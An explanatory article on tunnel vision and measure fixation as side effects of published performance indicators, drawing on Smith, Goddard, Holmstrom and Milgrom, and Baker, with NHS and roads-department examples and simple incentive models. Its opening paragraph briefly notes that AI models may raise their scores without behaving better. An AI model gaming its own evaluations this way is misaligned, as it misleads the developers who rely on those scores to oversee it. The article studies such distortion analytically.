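# Tunnel vision and measure fixation under performance indicators

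## What are tunnel vision and measure fixation?

Tunnel vision and measure fixation are two ways a public service can go wrong when a government judges it by a few published numbers. Staff with tunnel vision attend to the work that the numbers cover and neglect other work that matters. In measure fixation, staff raise the number without advancing the goal behind it. Both terms come from *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector* (1995), in which the University of York economist Peter Smith listed eight side effects of such publication. Developers train and test AI models against scores, so researchers now also ask whether a model has improved only in the respects its scores cover, or has scored better without behaving better.

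### Performance indicators and why governments publish them

A performance indicator is a number used to judge how well an organisation or person does their work. Examples are the share of patients who wait longer than a set time, a school's average exam mark and the percentage of reported crimes that the police solve. In *Unintended Behavioural Consequences of Publishing Performance Data*, McGinnes and Muthu Elandy describe how managers usually choose a measure to represent some function, follow it over time and set a target for it. Managers often also publish a league table, which ranks schools or hospitals by their scores. In an inspection, by contrast, an observer visits the service and judges it at first hand.

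Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, trace the idea of publishing such figures back at least to Jeremy Bentham's plans for managing prisons in the 1790s. It became a general method of government in the West in the 1980s, when economic decline and stiffer international competition pushed most western states into administrative reform. Van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, explain that the reformers, whose programme was called New Public Management, wanted politicians to decide policy and leave its execution to markets or to semi-independent bodies under contract. Each contract stated the task and the reward, and counts of goods delivered or services rendered were used to show whether the body had done the task. Governments that had controlled the inputs to a service now tried to control its outputs.

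The fullest account of the British case is *Performance indicators* (Bird, Cox and colleagues, 2005), the report of a Royal Statistical Society working party whose six members included Peter Smith. According to the report, systematic monitoring of British public services began in the 1980s and became central in the early 1990s with the Citizen's Charter, a government programme of minimum standards. Information technology had made records easier to keep, the public wanted services and professionals to answer for their work, and governments wanted value for money.

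Bird and colleagues say performance figures can be used to find out which policies work, to check the competence of particular practitioners or organisations, and to let voters hold ministers to account. The second has been the main use in practice, and it is the one that gives staff a personal reason to care about the figures.

New South Wales and the Republic of Ireland legislated against school league tables, and Wales and Northern Ireland stopped publishing theirs, partly because of the side effects. Elsewhere the practice continues. NHS England, which runs England's National Health Service (NHS), publishes more than 200 sets of reports, according to its *Statistical publications consultation* (2026). It plans to cut that number and bring the most important measures together in one place. NHS organisations are also ranked in league tables, and the Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders*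 (2026) points to key flaws in the design of these tables.

### Principal and agent

Economists describe the arrangement as a relation between a principal, who sets the goal and the measure, and an agent, who does the work that the measure covers. In a health service the principal may be a ministry and the agent a hospital, as in the study of Italy by Rotondo, Giovanelli and colleagues (2026), *The Consequences of Performance Measurement Systems in Multilevel Governance Health Systems*. The hospital may have different goals from the ministry, and it knows far more about what happens in its wards. An indicator gives the ministry some of this information, and a reward for a good figure gives the hospital a reason to share the ministry's goals.

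The reward can be money, reputation or job security. Italy pays its regions a small share of the national health fund for good results on one set of indicators. It also compares its hospitals on about 200 other indicators, with only their reputation at stake. Bevan and Hood observe that managers' jobs in England could depend on the published results.

*The use and usefulness of performance measures* (Propper and Wilson, 2003) describes two further features of public services that complicate the picture. Public servants have several tasks, such as making a service both efficient and fair, and several principals, including politicians, service users and professional bodies. Each thing that a principal values, such as prompt treatment or knowledge of science, is a dimension of performance. No practical set of indicators covers every dimension, and few indicators capture their own dimension perfectly.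 Bevan and Hood liken government by targets to synecdoche, a figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. A government that relies on targets has to assume that whatever it left out does not matter and that its measures are good enough for the rest.

### Smith's eight consequences

Two years before the 1995 paper, Smith had studied managers of maternity units whose work the government followed through a single figure, the rate of deaths around birth. He identified seven possible side effects and found evidence that some had occurred. The 1995 list has eight and applies to the public sector at large. Smith restated it with colleagues in two later papers on the NHS, Goddard, Mannion and Smith (1998), in *The NHS Performance Framework*, and Goddard and Smith (2001), in *Performance Measurement in the New NHS*. Besides tunnel vision and measure fixation, the eight are:

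- **Sub-optimisation:** staff pursue narrow local objectives at the expense of the organisation as a whole.
- **Myopia:** staff concentrate on the short term and neglect results that will take years to appear in any figure.
- **Misrepresentation:** staff manipulate the data, by anything from creative accounting to fraud, so that the record no longer matches what they did.
- **Misinterpretation:** readers of a figure draw the wrong conclusion because they cannot allow for everything that influenced it.
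- **Gaming:** staff change their behaviour for strategic advantage, for example by holding back this year to get an easier target next year.
- **Ossification:** a rigid system of measurement discourages an organisation from changing how it works.

Goddard and Smith concede that the items overlap, and they added a ninth, complacency, for managers content with a safe place in the middle of the rankings. Li and Evans (2022), in *Incentivizing performance in health care*, identified 48 unintended consequences, some of them welcome, from a review of 41 papers and interviews with 147 people in Ontario. Measure fixation and tunnel vision were among those the papers reported most often. However, this reflects what researchers write about, and the interviewees gave more prominence to other things, such as paperwork and low morale.

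Some evidence suggests that people inside public services recognise Smith's list. Van Thiel and Leeuw cite a 1997 survey of 104 British primary head teachers by Fitz-Gibbon, in which every item except ossification came up in answers to open questions. These answers show that head teachers had met the problems, but give little indication of how common or serious they were.

### The two definitions

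Goddard and Smith define tunnel vision as concentration on the areas in the indicator scheme "to the exclusion of other important unmeasured areas". They define measure fixation as the "pursuit of success as measured rather than as intended".

Goddard and colleagues explain that any system of measurement is partial. To change behaviour, it must lead people to give more attention to the measured work, which leaves them less for everything else. Tunnel vision is the resulting neglect of unmeasured work. The designers therefore wanted some shift of effort, and it becomes a fault only when the neglected work had value of its own.

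Measure fixation can occur even on a dimension that everyone agrees is important and that the scheme covers. The problem is then the choice of measure. A government can measure waiting for treatment, for example, by the average wait, the longest wait or the share of patients who wait beyond some limit. The NHS of the 1990s concentrated on exceptionally long waits, and Goddard and colleagues remark that nothing compelled that choice. Once the government has chosen a measure, managers may find ways to do well on it that do little for the purpose behind it.

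Tunnel vision therefore harms a dimension of performance that has no indicator, while the improvement on the measured dimension may be real. In measure fixation, the indicator improves but the dimension it stands for does not, or improves less than the indicator does.

Neither term implies bad faith. A nurse who drops unmeasured work because the ward is short of time may believe she is doing what her employer wants. Smith's term for entering false times in the record is misrepresentation. The meaning of "gaming" varies by author. Smith uses it narrowly for strategic behaviour such as holding back to get an easier target, while Bevan and Hood use it for a wider range of responses, including both neglecting unmeasured work and "hitting the target and missing the point".

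### A clinic with one indicator

To see the difference, suppose a ministry wants a walk-in clinic to treat people promptly and to phone them after they go home to check for infected wounds or bad reactions to drugs. It publishes one figure, the percentage of patients whom staff see within thirty minutes of arrival. The figure starts at 60 per cent, and the ministry makes it known that it expects 90.

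It would be tunnel vision for the manager to reach 90 per cent by moving nurses from the telephones to the treatment rooms. Patients would get treatment sooner, and the published figure would accurately reflect this. But most of those who have gone home would no longer get a call, and nobody would notice the infected wounds.

In a case of measure fixation, the manager would instead leave the nurses where they are and post a receptionist at the door. The receptionist greets each patient within a few minutes, takes a name and stops the clock, because the ministry's rules count any contact with staff as being seen. The patient still waits as long as before, and follow-up calls go on as usual.

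| | At the outset | Nurses move to treatment rooms | Receptionist stops the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure: seen within 30 minutes | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Average wait for treatment | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Patients who get a follow-up call | 90% | 30% | 90% |

The ministry sees only the first row, in which the two responses are identical. The manager could also combine them by taking someone off the telephones to greet patients. Patients would then lose their follow-up calls, and their waits would be no shorter.

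Bevan and Hood make the same point about real targets. When a service reports that it has met all its targets, the people in charge cannot tell which of four things has happened unless they know how far they can trust the managers. All may be well. The service may have met its targets by neglecting work that nobody measures, which is tunnel vision, or in a way that defeats their purpose, which is measure fixation. Or it may have missed the targets and falsified the data. Real practices are seldom as easy to classify as the clinic's, and researchers have sometimes put the same practice under different headings.

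### Smith's verdict on publication

Despite these problems, Smith accepted that it was desirable for governments to publish performance data. But he argued that the thinking behind the schemes rested on inadequate models of production and control, and concluded that most schemes would fail unless their designers took these deficiencies seriously.

The model of production behind performance indicators is roughly a simple factory, where an organisation takes in resources and turns out well-defined products. The ratio of one output to one input is then an adequate indicator. But much of what public services produce is hard to identify, may take years to appear, and may be the joint work of several organisations. For instance, a school affects truancy and, through it, a range of wider social problems, and exam results measure none of these effects.

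The model of control is a feedback loop, like a thermostat. Managers set objectives, choose indicators to reflect them, set targets, compare results with the targets and correct course. Unlike a thermometer, however, hospital staff have a stake in the results. Goddard and colleagues complained that the official plans for the NHS in 1997 and 1998 had largely ignored the effect of indicators on behaviour.

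McGinnes and Muthu Elandy interpret Smith's remark about models differently. They see the main error as assuming that an organisation controls its own results, when location and the kind of patients or pupils it serves may explain most of the variation. That is a fair criticism of league tables, but it applies more to misinterpretation than to tunnel vision or measure fixation, which concern how staff respond to the indicator.

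Smith's later papers with colleagues are milder than his forecast of failure. Goddard and colleagues welcomed the new national framework for the NHS as an improvement on earlier methods but asked for caution in using it. Goddard and Smith advised local managers to treat indicators as "can-openers", meaning that managers should investigate an odd figure and decide what to do based on what they find. For example, a hospital's patients may stay unusually long because doctors make their rounds too late in the day for anyone to arrange transport home. The recent Italian study supports the milder position, since Rotondo and colleagues found that measurement had benefits, such as comparison between providers and greater openness, alongside the familiar side effects.

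It is hard to tell whether a scheme does more good than harm, and the scheme's own figures are a poor guide. Goddard and colleagues give the example of the Patient's Charter, the health service's version of the Citizen's Charter. The government declared it a success because waits for hospital admission had become shorter. But waiting time was the Charter's main measure, and the government's evidence did not show what had happened to care that the Charter did not cover.

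## How can the two be told apart in a real case?

Researchers who start from Smith's definitions can still classify the same case differently. English hospitals in the 1990s had a target of seeing every accident and emergency patient within five minutes. Some met it by employing a "hello nurse" just to make contact with each patient within that time. Goddard and colleagues, including Smith, heard of the practice in 1998 in interviews with staff of eight hospital trusts and the bodies that funded and supervised them, and listed it under tunnel vision. In 2001 Goddard and Smith gave it as an example of measure fixation.

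The 1998 paper defines measure fixation in its theoretical part, but does not include it among the five headings for its findings. The paper lists the hello nurse among tactics for meeting waiting-time targets, next to complaints from managers that the targets absorbed money they would have preferred to spend on something else. In this context, the concern is that the nurse's salary could have paid for other care. The 2001 paper also mentions the cost, but puts more weight on how little a greeting may do for the patient. Neither paper has figures on the cost or on what the greeting does for patients.

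Later writers have also changed the definitions. Lester, Hannon and Campbell (2011), in *Identifying unintended consequences of quality indicators*, interviewed 57 staff in 24 English family practices about a pilot of 13 possible new indicators. They concluded that measure fixation was the main side effect, but they meant "an inappropriate attention on isolated aspects of care", which is close to Smith's tunnel vision. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's summary of the paper, they used "tunnel vision" to mean missing important contextual information because of a focus on measures. An example would be a doctor who records a patient's blood pressure but never learns that the patient's wife has just died.

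Van Thiel and Leeuw quote Smith's definitions but then use the terms differently. In their account, measure fixation occurs when staff learn which aspects of their work matter to the principal, and tunnel vision is a way of writing reports in which an organisation emphasises whatever is easy to count and leaves out the rest. Their example of measure fixation is American teachers who built the curriculum around the expected test and helped pupils to cheat on it. Under Smith's definitions, this example would include at least two different problems, since dropping untested material is tunnel vision and helping a pupil to cheat is closer to misrepresentation.

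### Why counting the labels does not help

The table of side effects in Li and Evans's review cites 17 works for tunnel vision and 12 for measure fixation, including eight cited for both. It also cites 16 for gaming, 13 for misrepresentation and six for myopia. These counts do not show whether tunnel vision or measure fixation is more common. Nor are they shares of the 41 papers in the review, because the table cites nearly 60 works altogether.

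The numbers are weak evidence of how often anything happens in hospitals. A work counts once whether it documents a hundred incidents or mentions the problem in passing, and the 41 papers were mostly qualitative studies, literature reviews and discussion papers. A literature review that repeats Smith's list adds one to the count for every item on it. Li and Evans also searched for papers that contained phrases such as "unintended consequences" or "perverse effects", so a scheme that ran without trouble was unlikely to be included. They did not assess the quality of the studies, which was reasonable because they wanted a typology rather than an estimate. The confusion over definitions also affects the count, since Lester and colleagues' study is counted under both labels.

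To estimate frequency, a researcher would have to take a sample of schemes, including dull ones, and apply the same test to each.

### A test with two questions

Such a test can be built from the definitions. It needs an audit measure, meaning an independent measure of the same dimension that carries no reward. It also needs some information about displacement, which is a fall in unmeasured work because effort has moved to measured work. The questions are then:

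- **The audit question:** did an audit measure of the same dimension rise with the score?
- **The displacement question:** did other valued dimensions fall, compared with what would have happened anyway?

Suppose a town council judges its roads department by the share of reported potholes closed within a week. The department also clears the drains, but the council has no figure for that work. Over a year, the share of potholes closed on time rises from 50 to 90 per cent. As an audit measure, the council pays a surveyor from outside the department to drive the same sample of streets every month and count the holes. There are four possible combinations of answers.

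| | Other valued work holds up | Other valued work falls |
|---|---|---|
| Audit measure improves with the score | Genuine improvement. The department buys a better machine and mends more holes, and the drains stay clear. | Tunnel vision. Crews leave the drains to mend holes. The streets are smoother, but they flood. |
| Audit measure does not improve | Measure fixation. Crews passing a hole tip in loose gravel and report it closed. Rain washes the gravel out. The drains stay clear. | Both. The department takes crews off the drains to tip gravel into holes. The holes come back and the streets flood. |

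Most real cases will fall between the cells. If the surveyor finds somewhat fewer holes, but the improvement is much smaller than the department's figure shows, part of the rise in that figure was real and the rest was measure fixation. Reporting how much of the rise the audit measure confirms is more informative than a yes or no.

The test also departs from Smith's definitions because its two questions concern results rather than what staff attend to and pursue. This is mostly an advantage, since attention is hard to observe. But a department will pass even if its staff think only about potholes, provided they work longer hours so that the drains do not suffer. That seems right to me for judging the scheme, though the staff might disagree.

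### What data each question needs

For the audit question, an investigator needs a measure that covers the same dimension as the score, that staff have no reason to influence, and that goes back to before the reward began. Sometimes it is enough to measure from a different starting point. Van Thiel and Leeuw retell a case from Smith in which the NHS had agreed that nobody should spend more than two years on the waiting list for an operation. Recorded waits fell, but they were counted from the patient's first hospital consultation, and hospitals had postponed those consultations. Measuring from the family doctor's referral to the operation would have shown that patients waited as long as before.

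An audit measure can also show that a score is too harsh. In the Netherlands, the share of crimes solved by the police fell while the police were arresting more offenders and the courts were punishing more of them. Van Thiel and Leeuw cite Wiebrens and Essers, who attribute the fall to two changes. Crime had become more violent, but the indicator gave a serious crime the same weight as a petty one. The police were also arresting more people in groups for a single offence, which lowered the number of crimes per offender. The indicator had become a worse measure of police performance without anybody trying to influence it.

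The audit measure might have improved without the scheme, so an improvement alone is not enough. After New York began to publish death rates for surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, the adjusted rates fell notably. Goddard and colleagues report two objections. Greene and Wintfeld argued that hospitals may have recorded more of their patients' risk factors, which would lower the adjusted rates even if just as many patients died. Ghali and colleagues found a similar improvement in Massachusetts, which did not publish such figures. An independent reading of the patients' notes would help to test the first objection, but only a comparison with somewhere without published figures, like Massachusetts, helps with the second.

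The displacement question depends on comparison even more. If blocked drains increase by a fifth during a wet autumn both in the town and in a similar town with no pothole target, the target probably did no harm. If they stay level in the town but fall by a fifth in the other one, the target may have done harm even though the drains are no worse than before.

Information about the neglected work is also harder to find, since nobody publishes a figure for it. Van Thiel and Leeuw suggest going to outside sources such as an ombudsman, grassroots organisations or panels of clients. Interviews with staff help too, and gave Goddard and colleagues most of their information about the eight trusts. But if a manager says that waiting-time targets draw money away from other care, further evidence is still needed to show that the other care got worse.

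The audit question is also easier to settle than the displacement question. One good audit measure may be enough to answer it. The displacement question covers everything else the principal values, and an investigator can check only the things that come to mind. A finding of "no tunnel vision" therefore applies only to what the investigator checked.

For the hello nurse, the audit measure would be the time until a doctor or nurse begins to assess or treat the patient. If that time did not change, the hospital had measure fixation. Whether it also had tunnel vision depends on where the nurse came from. A hospital that took her off a ward may have made care there worse, and belongs in the bottom right cell of the table. A hospital that received extra money for the post belongs in the bottom left. If the nurse sometimes noticed that a new arrival was gravely ill and fetched a doctor, a little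 of the improvement was real. Both published classifications could be correct, for different hospitals or even for the same one.

### Misrepresentation, gaming and myopia

Three other items on Smith's list are easy to confuse with these two.

In both misrepresentation and measure fixation, the score improves but the audit measure does not. The difference is that under measure fixation the record is true, so a patient recorded as greeted within five minutes really was. If the nurse had greeted him after fifteen minutes and written down four, the hospital would have misrepresented its performance. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to compare a sample of records with what staff actually did.

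Even then, some practices are hard to classify. Goddard and colleagues heard of hospitals that left an outpatient clinic out of the calculation if the consultant had been off sick or called to casualty. Others listed a procedure second on a patient's record when they were under pressure to do it less often, because the official return included only the first item. Most of the staff involved said they were "massaging" the data rather than misrepresenting it. In Ontario, an administrator told Li and Evans about a service that suddenly appeared to see more than half of its patients on the day of referral. The administrator suspected that the service had redefined the date of referral as whatever was convenient.

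Manipulating records can also harm the work itself. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Marschke and Courty studied a large government organisation whose staff reported their results strategically to get the largest awards. They tested whether this affected only the accounting or also took staff time and other resources away from productive work, and found that it had a negative effect on the organisation's true goal. An investigator who finds a manipulated score should therefore still check whether effort was displaced from productive work.

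Gaming is the most troublesome of the three terms. In Smith's narrow sense, it lowers the current score, so it is easy to distinguish from measure fixation. Family doctors, for example, could prescribe few generic drugs in the year that sets the baseline. Li and Evans define gaming as deliberately manipulating behaviour to appear a better performer, and their examples are picking easy patients and stopping the clock on waiting times. The receptionist in the walk-in clinic is gaming by that definition. Li and Evans list measure fixation separately, but many waiting-time cases seem hard to assign to one or the other. Smith's sense is more useful for distinguishing the causes of a high score.

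Myopia resembles tunnel vision, except that the neglected results lie in the future. Goddard and Smith give the example of an expensive drug that helps people stop smoking. It strains a family doctor's budget this year but may save money and improve health much later. One way to tell the two apart is to call the neglect myopia if the neglected work will affect the indicator, but only after many years, and tunnel vision if it never will. A two-year study may find no displacement in either case, because the damage has not had time to appear.

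### Courty and Marschke's test for distortion

Often there is no audit measure of the particular dimension, but there is some overall measure of the organisation's goal. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke devised a test for this situation in *A general test for distortions in performance measures* (2008). Because staff usually hide undesirable responses from researchers, the test compares how closely the indicator tracks the true goal before and after it starts to carry a reward. If the association weakens, the indicator is distorted, which means that staff can raise it in ways that do not serve the goal equally well.

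Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, illustrate the idea with sales staff and customer satisfaction. Before satisfaction affects pay, a high figure may be a good sign that an employee is valuable to the company. Once it affects pay, an employee can raise it by selling at very low prices or giving the goods away, so it becomes a weaker sign of value. A company that chose the measure because of the earlier correlation would have been misled, since that correlation could not reflect tricks that nobody yet had a reason to use.

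A simplified version shows the arithmetic. Let *g* be the good work each agency does anyway and *c* the extra effort the reward brings out. The indicator counts both equally, so the score is *p* = *g* + *c*. The true value of the agency's work is *V* = *g* + *mc*, where *m* is the value of a unit of extra effort. Before the reward there is no extra effort, so *p* and *V* are equal. Afterwards, *c* varies between agencies. Suppose it varies as much as *g* and independently of *g*, and set both variances to 1. The covariance of *p* and *V* is then 1 + *m*, and their correlation is (1 + *m*) / √(2(1 + *m*²)).

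| Worth of the extra effort (*m*) | Correlation of score and true value | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| No reward yet, so no extra effort | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| As much as the good work (1) | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| A little (0.2) | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Nothing (0) | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Less than nothing (−0.2) | 0.55 | 0.8 |

The correlation falls whenever the extra effort is worth less than the indicator implies, but the covariance falls below its old level only if that effort does harm. These tests correspond to two criteria that Sloof and van Praag take from Courty and Marschke. A fall in the correlation shows distortion, which may only be useful work done in the wrong proportions, while a fall in the covariance shows what they call gaming, meaning unproductive action that raises the score and harms the goal. The covariance criterion holds only if incentives as a whole have not weakened. If they have, agencies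 might differ less in their good work, and the covariance could fall for that reason alone.

The distinction between useful work in the wrong proportions and gaming corresponds poorly to the one between tunnel vision and measure fixation. In the simplified version, suppose that every extra hour the crews spend on potholes replaces an hour on drains that was worth more to the town. The extra effort has negative net value, so the covariance falls, even though the crews mended real holes and the case is one of tunnel vision. A harmless greeting by an existing member of staff is measure fixation, but it is worth roughly nothing and leaves the covariance unchanged. The criterion is useful for separating harmful responses from harmless ones, but finding out whether the measured dimension itself improved still requires an audit measure.

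The test's name has added to the confusion over gaming. An earlier version of the paper was titled *A General Test of Gaming*, and in it Courty and Marschke used "gaming" for dysfunctional responses to incentives in general. The published title refers to distortions instead.

Courty and Marschke applied the test to agencies that ran a US government job-training programme, where new performance measures were introduced in a natural experiment. Sloof and van Praag describe the result as weak support for distortion. They themselves studied listed American companies that began, mostly in the mid-1990s, to pay executives according to Economic Value Added, a measure of profit after a charge for the capital the company uses. The true goal in their study was the return to shareholders relative to other companies.

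These companies had chosen the measure themselves, and a board may be most likely to adopt a measure when it happens to have tracked the company's value unusually well. The association will then tend to weaken even if executives change nothing. General economic conditions may also have changed. Sloof and van Praag therefore compared the adopters with two control groups of companies that had not adopted the measure, one matched on size and industry and the other chosen to deal with self-selection. They concluded that the measure was distorted and that executives gamed it. They had to approximate the measure from company accounts, without the adjustments recommended by the firm that sells it, but they expected this to matter little. They also point out that the measure may still be better than the alternatives, since probably every usable measure is distorted to some degree.

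For most public services, the obstacle to telling the two apart is finding *V*. A listed company's share price can serve as *V*, but a hospital has no single figure for the worth of everything it does. If it had one, the ministry could use that figure as the indicator, and much of the problem would go away.

### How finely to draw the dimensions

The two-question test requires the researcher to decide what counts as a separate dimension, and the answer can depend on that decision. An overall measure of value at least does not require this choice.

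In another tactic that Goddard and colleagues recorded, a hospital shortened its waiting list cheaply by treating all of its cataract patients and leaving people who needed more expensive operations waiting. If waiting for surgery is one dimension, an audit measure that gives due weight to how badly each patient needs an operation may show little or no improvement, which would make this measure fixation. If cataract surgery and other surgery are separate dimensions, the cataract patients gained and the others may have lost, which would make it tunnel vision. Goddard and colleagues classified it as tunnel vision.

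Goddard and Smith made the opposite choice in a similar case. A two-week limit on the wait for a first appointment for suspected cancer may favour people who might have cancer over people who do, and may lengthen the average wait of all cancer patients. They called this measure fixation, which makes sense if the dimension is prompt care for people with cancer. Someone who treats prompt diagnosis and prompt treatment as separate dimensions would call it tunnel vision. Li and Evans's interviewees also described tunnel vision at two scales. Some meant that the indicators covered only fragments of a cancer patient's care. Others meant that surgeons gave cancer patients priority over people with, say, rheumatic disease, because only cancer surgery had a waiting-time measure.

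A sceptic could go further and argue that the distinction depends only on how broadly the dimensions are defined, so that any case can go under either heading. If "good public service" is the only dimension, all tunnel vision becomes measure fixation, because the score rose and good service did not. All measure fixation becomes tunnel vision if the dimensions are as narrow as the indicators themselves. The hello nurse then really improved "contact within five minutes" and neglected "treatment".

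I think it survives, provided that there are some limits on the list.

The principal should write the list before seeing any results. An item belongs on it only if the principal would pay to improve that item even if nothing else changed. No council would pay to have a pothole report marked as closed while the pothole remains, so "reports closed" does not belong on the list. The same rule keeps the list from being too coarse. A council that would pay for better drains even if the road surface stayed the same has to list drains and road surface separately.

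With these limits, some cases get the same classification on every acceptable list. Gravel that washes out in the first rain is measure fixation, because nothing the council values has improved. Smooth streets that flood are tunnel vision, because the council has gained one thing it values and lost another. The cataract case stays open, because a ministry that cares only about the total burden of waiting will classify it differently from one that feels a separate obligation to each group of patients. Their disagreement is about what the health service owes to whom, and more data on waiting times would not resolve it. A researcher who classifies such a case should state the list of dimensions with the verdict, so that a reader with a different list can reclassify it from the same facts.

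## What produces each of them?

Tunnel vision arises because a reward for measurable work can draw effort away from work that nobody can measure, as Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Measure fixation arises when a measure also rewards actions that add no value. George Baker of Harvard Business School explained this a year later with a closely related model.

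### Several tasks and one pool of effort

In earlier models of incentives, the agent had only one task. The main drawback of performance pay in these models was risk, because measured performance depends partly on luck and most people don't want their income to. The models could not explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks, or one task with several dimensions.

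"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" opens with a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought they would drill the basic skills covered by the tests and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing. A model with a single task cannot represent this shift of effort between tasks.

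Suppose a teacher divides her attention between basic skills, which the school can measure, and creative thinking, which it cannot. The burden of the job depends only on her total effort, so more effort on one task makes effort on the other harder to give. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people like to work up to a point. On a fixed wage, the teacher therefore works until another hour would be unpleasant. She does not mind how she divides those hours, so she is willing to follow the school's wishes.

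Now the school adds a bonus for test results. An hour on basic skills brings extra pay and an hour on creative thinking brings none, although both are equally tiring, so the teacher moves all her time to basic skills. Even a tiny bonus causes this shift, and a larger one makes her work longer, but only on the tested material. Few real teachers would go that far. The shift is complete only because the two tasks are assumed to be perfect substitutes in the teacher's effort. With weaker substitution, it would be smaller.

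### Why a fixed wage can be best

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove their result on fixed wages for a builder remodelling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the builder gives these unmeasured things no attention.

With no bonus for punctuality, the builder works the hours he does not mind working and splits them as the homeowner prefers. With a bonus, he puts all his effort into finishing on time, and the job is worthless. A penalty for punctuality would make him ignore the deadline and work less overall. The fixed wage is therefore best. This holds even if the builder does not mind risk, so it does not rely on the older argument about luck.

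The argument depends on the assumption about the unmeasured work. A homeowner who could tolerate a rude builder and a rough finish might do better by offering a large bonus for speed. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities that compete with it become harder to measure. A principal can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for competing tasks, but only the second is possible when the task can't be measured.

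Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for this in fast food. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales after paying royalties. Managers of the company-owned restaurants, which were otherwise very similar to the franchised ones, typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profits. Their explanation is that a franchisee benefits from the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might run it down.

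The pattern fits the theory, but it shows how companies set pay, not what managers would have neglected under a different scheme. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention another possible reason why homeowners seldom include a bonus for punctuality in building contracts. Homeowners often change the design during the work, which would void such a clause.

### Rewards for actions that add no value

The teacher in this model does teach basic skills better. Baker was concerned with measures that can rise without any such improvement. In his account, when choosing what to do, the agent knows how much each possible action would raise the measure and how much good it would do, but the principal does not. A stronger reward makes the agent use this knowledge more, which is useful when the actions that raise the measure also do good. But as Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) explain in *Misaligned Agents*, it also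 moves resources to wherever they easily raise the measure, even if they do little for actual output.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, retells several cases from business. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on the repairs customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary repairs. At the food company Heinz, division managers received a bonus only if earnings had risen since the previous year. They delivered steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance, at some cost to the firm.

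Holmstrom and Milgrom were aware of this problem too, and say in a footnote that their model could be rewritten so that the difficulty comes from manipulation of the measure instead of random error in it. In another footnote, they illustrate the distortions of testing with a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her geography pupils the answers to a state test. She is a poor illustration of their theory, because she raised the scores without teaching either tested or untested skills, instead of moving effort from one to the other.

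Gibbons presents the two problems as mirror images. Suppose there are only two actions. If both are valuable but the measure counts only the first, a reward cannot encourage the second, which has the structure of tunnel vision. If only the first is valuable but the measure counts both, the reward also encourages the second, even though it is irrelevant to the goal. This case has the structure of measure fixation.

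In some jobs, neither problem matters much. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a firm that fits car windscreens, where output rose after the firm replaced salaries with payment per windscreen. Fitting a windscreen is a narrow task that is easy to monitor. Gibbons regards the case as an exception.

### An example with three actions

The town's roads department illustrates both problems. Its crews can mend potholes, tip gravel into them or clear the drains. The council values mended holes and clear drains equally, but its indicator leaves out drains and counts gravel-filled holes as mended.

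In Gibbons's notation, mending, gravel and drains have value weights *f* = (1, 0, 1) and measure weights *g* = (1, 1, 0). The crews' cost of effort is half the sum of the squares of the three efforts. One unit of mending costs 1/2 and two units cost 2, because each additional unit is harder than the last. Crews receive a bonus *b* for each point on the indicator and, for now, care only about the bonus and the cost of effort.

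A crew increases each activity until the cost of a little more effort equals the bonus for it. With this cost function, the effort on each activity is *b* times its weight in the measure. The surplus is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort, or *b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²|*g*|². Here *f*·*g* is the product of the two weights for each activity, added up over all activities, and |*g*|² is the sum of the squared measure weights. The bonus that maximizes the surplus is (*f*·*g*)/|*g*|², which gives a surplus of (*f*·*g*)²/(2|*g*|²).

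If the council could direct the crews, it would ask for one unit of mending and one of drain clearing, which would be worth 2 and cost 1, for a surplus of 1. With a bonus rate of 1, the crews instead do one unit of mending and one of graveling. This work is worth 1 and costs 1, so the surplus is zero. Halving the bonus rate raises the surplus to 1/4, the highest the bonus can achieve.

| What the indicator counts | Measure weights | Best bonus | Effort on mending, gravel, drains | Surplus |
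|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mending and gravel | (1, 1, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/4 |
| Mending only | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| Mending, gravel and drains | (1, 1, 1) | 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Mending and drains | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

Correcting one flaw leaves the loss from the other. Here, measuring the drains is worth more than ceasing to count gravel, but the order would reverse if a unit of drain clearing were worth less than about 0.73 of a unit of mending.

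The example assumes that gravel takes as much effort as proper mending, which favors the scheme. Crews still use gravel because the first hour of gravel is easier than the last hour of mending. If any given amount of gravel took only a quarter as much effort, the best bonus would drop to 1/5 and the surplus to 1/10. The score under the best bonus would still be 1, but proper mending would account for a fifth of it instead of half.

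In later work (2002), Baker describes how well a measure suits a goal by the angle between *f* and *g*. Under these assumptions, the best bonus achieves a share of the ideal surplus equal to the squared cosine of that angle. For the original indicator the angle is 60 degrees, so the share is a quarter. Gibbons gives another reason not to choose a measure for its correlation with the goal. A division's earnings and the firm's share price may move together because both follow the business cycle, but a bonus on earnings may still lead managers to ignore the long run.

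However, the angle does not show which of the two problems a measure has. In both of Gibbons's two-action cases, the angle is 45 degrees and the best bonus achieves half of the ideal surplus. But the principal should halve the bonus if the measure counts a worthless action, and keep it at its full rate of 1 if the measure only misses a valuable one.

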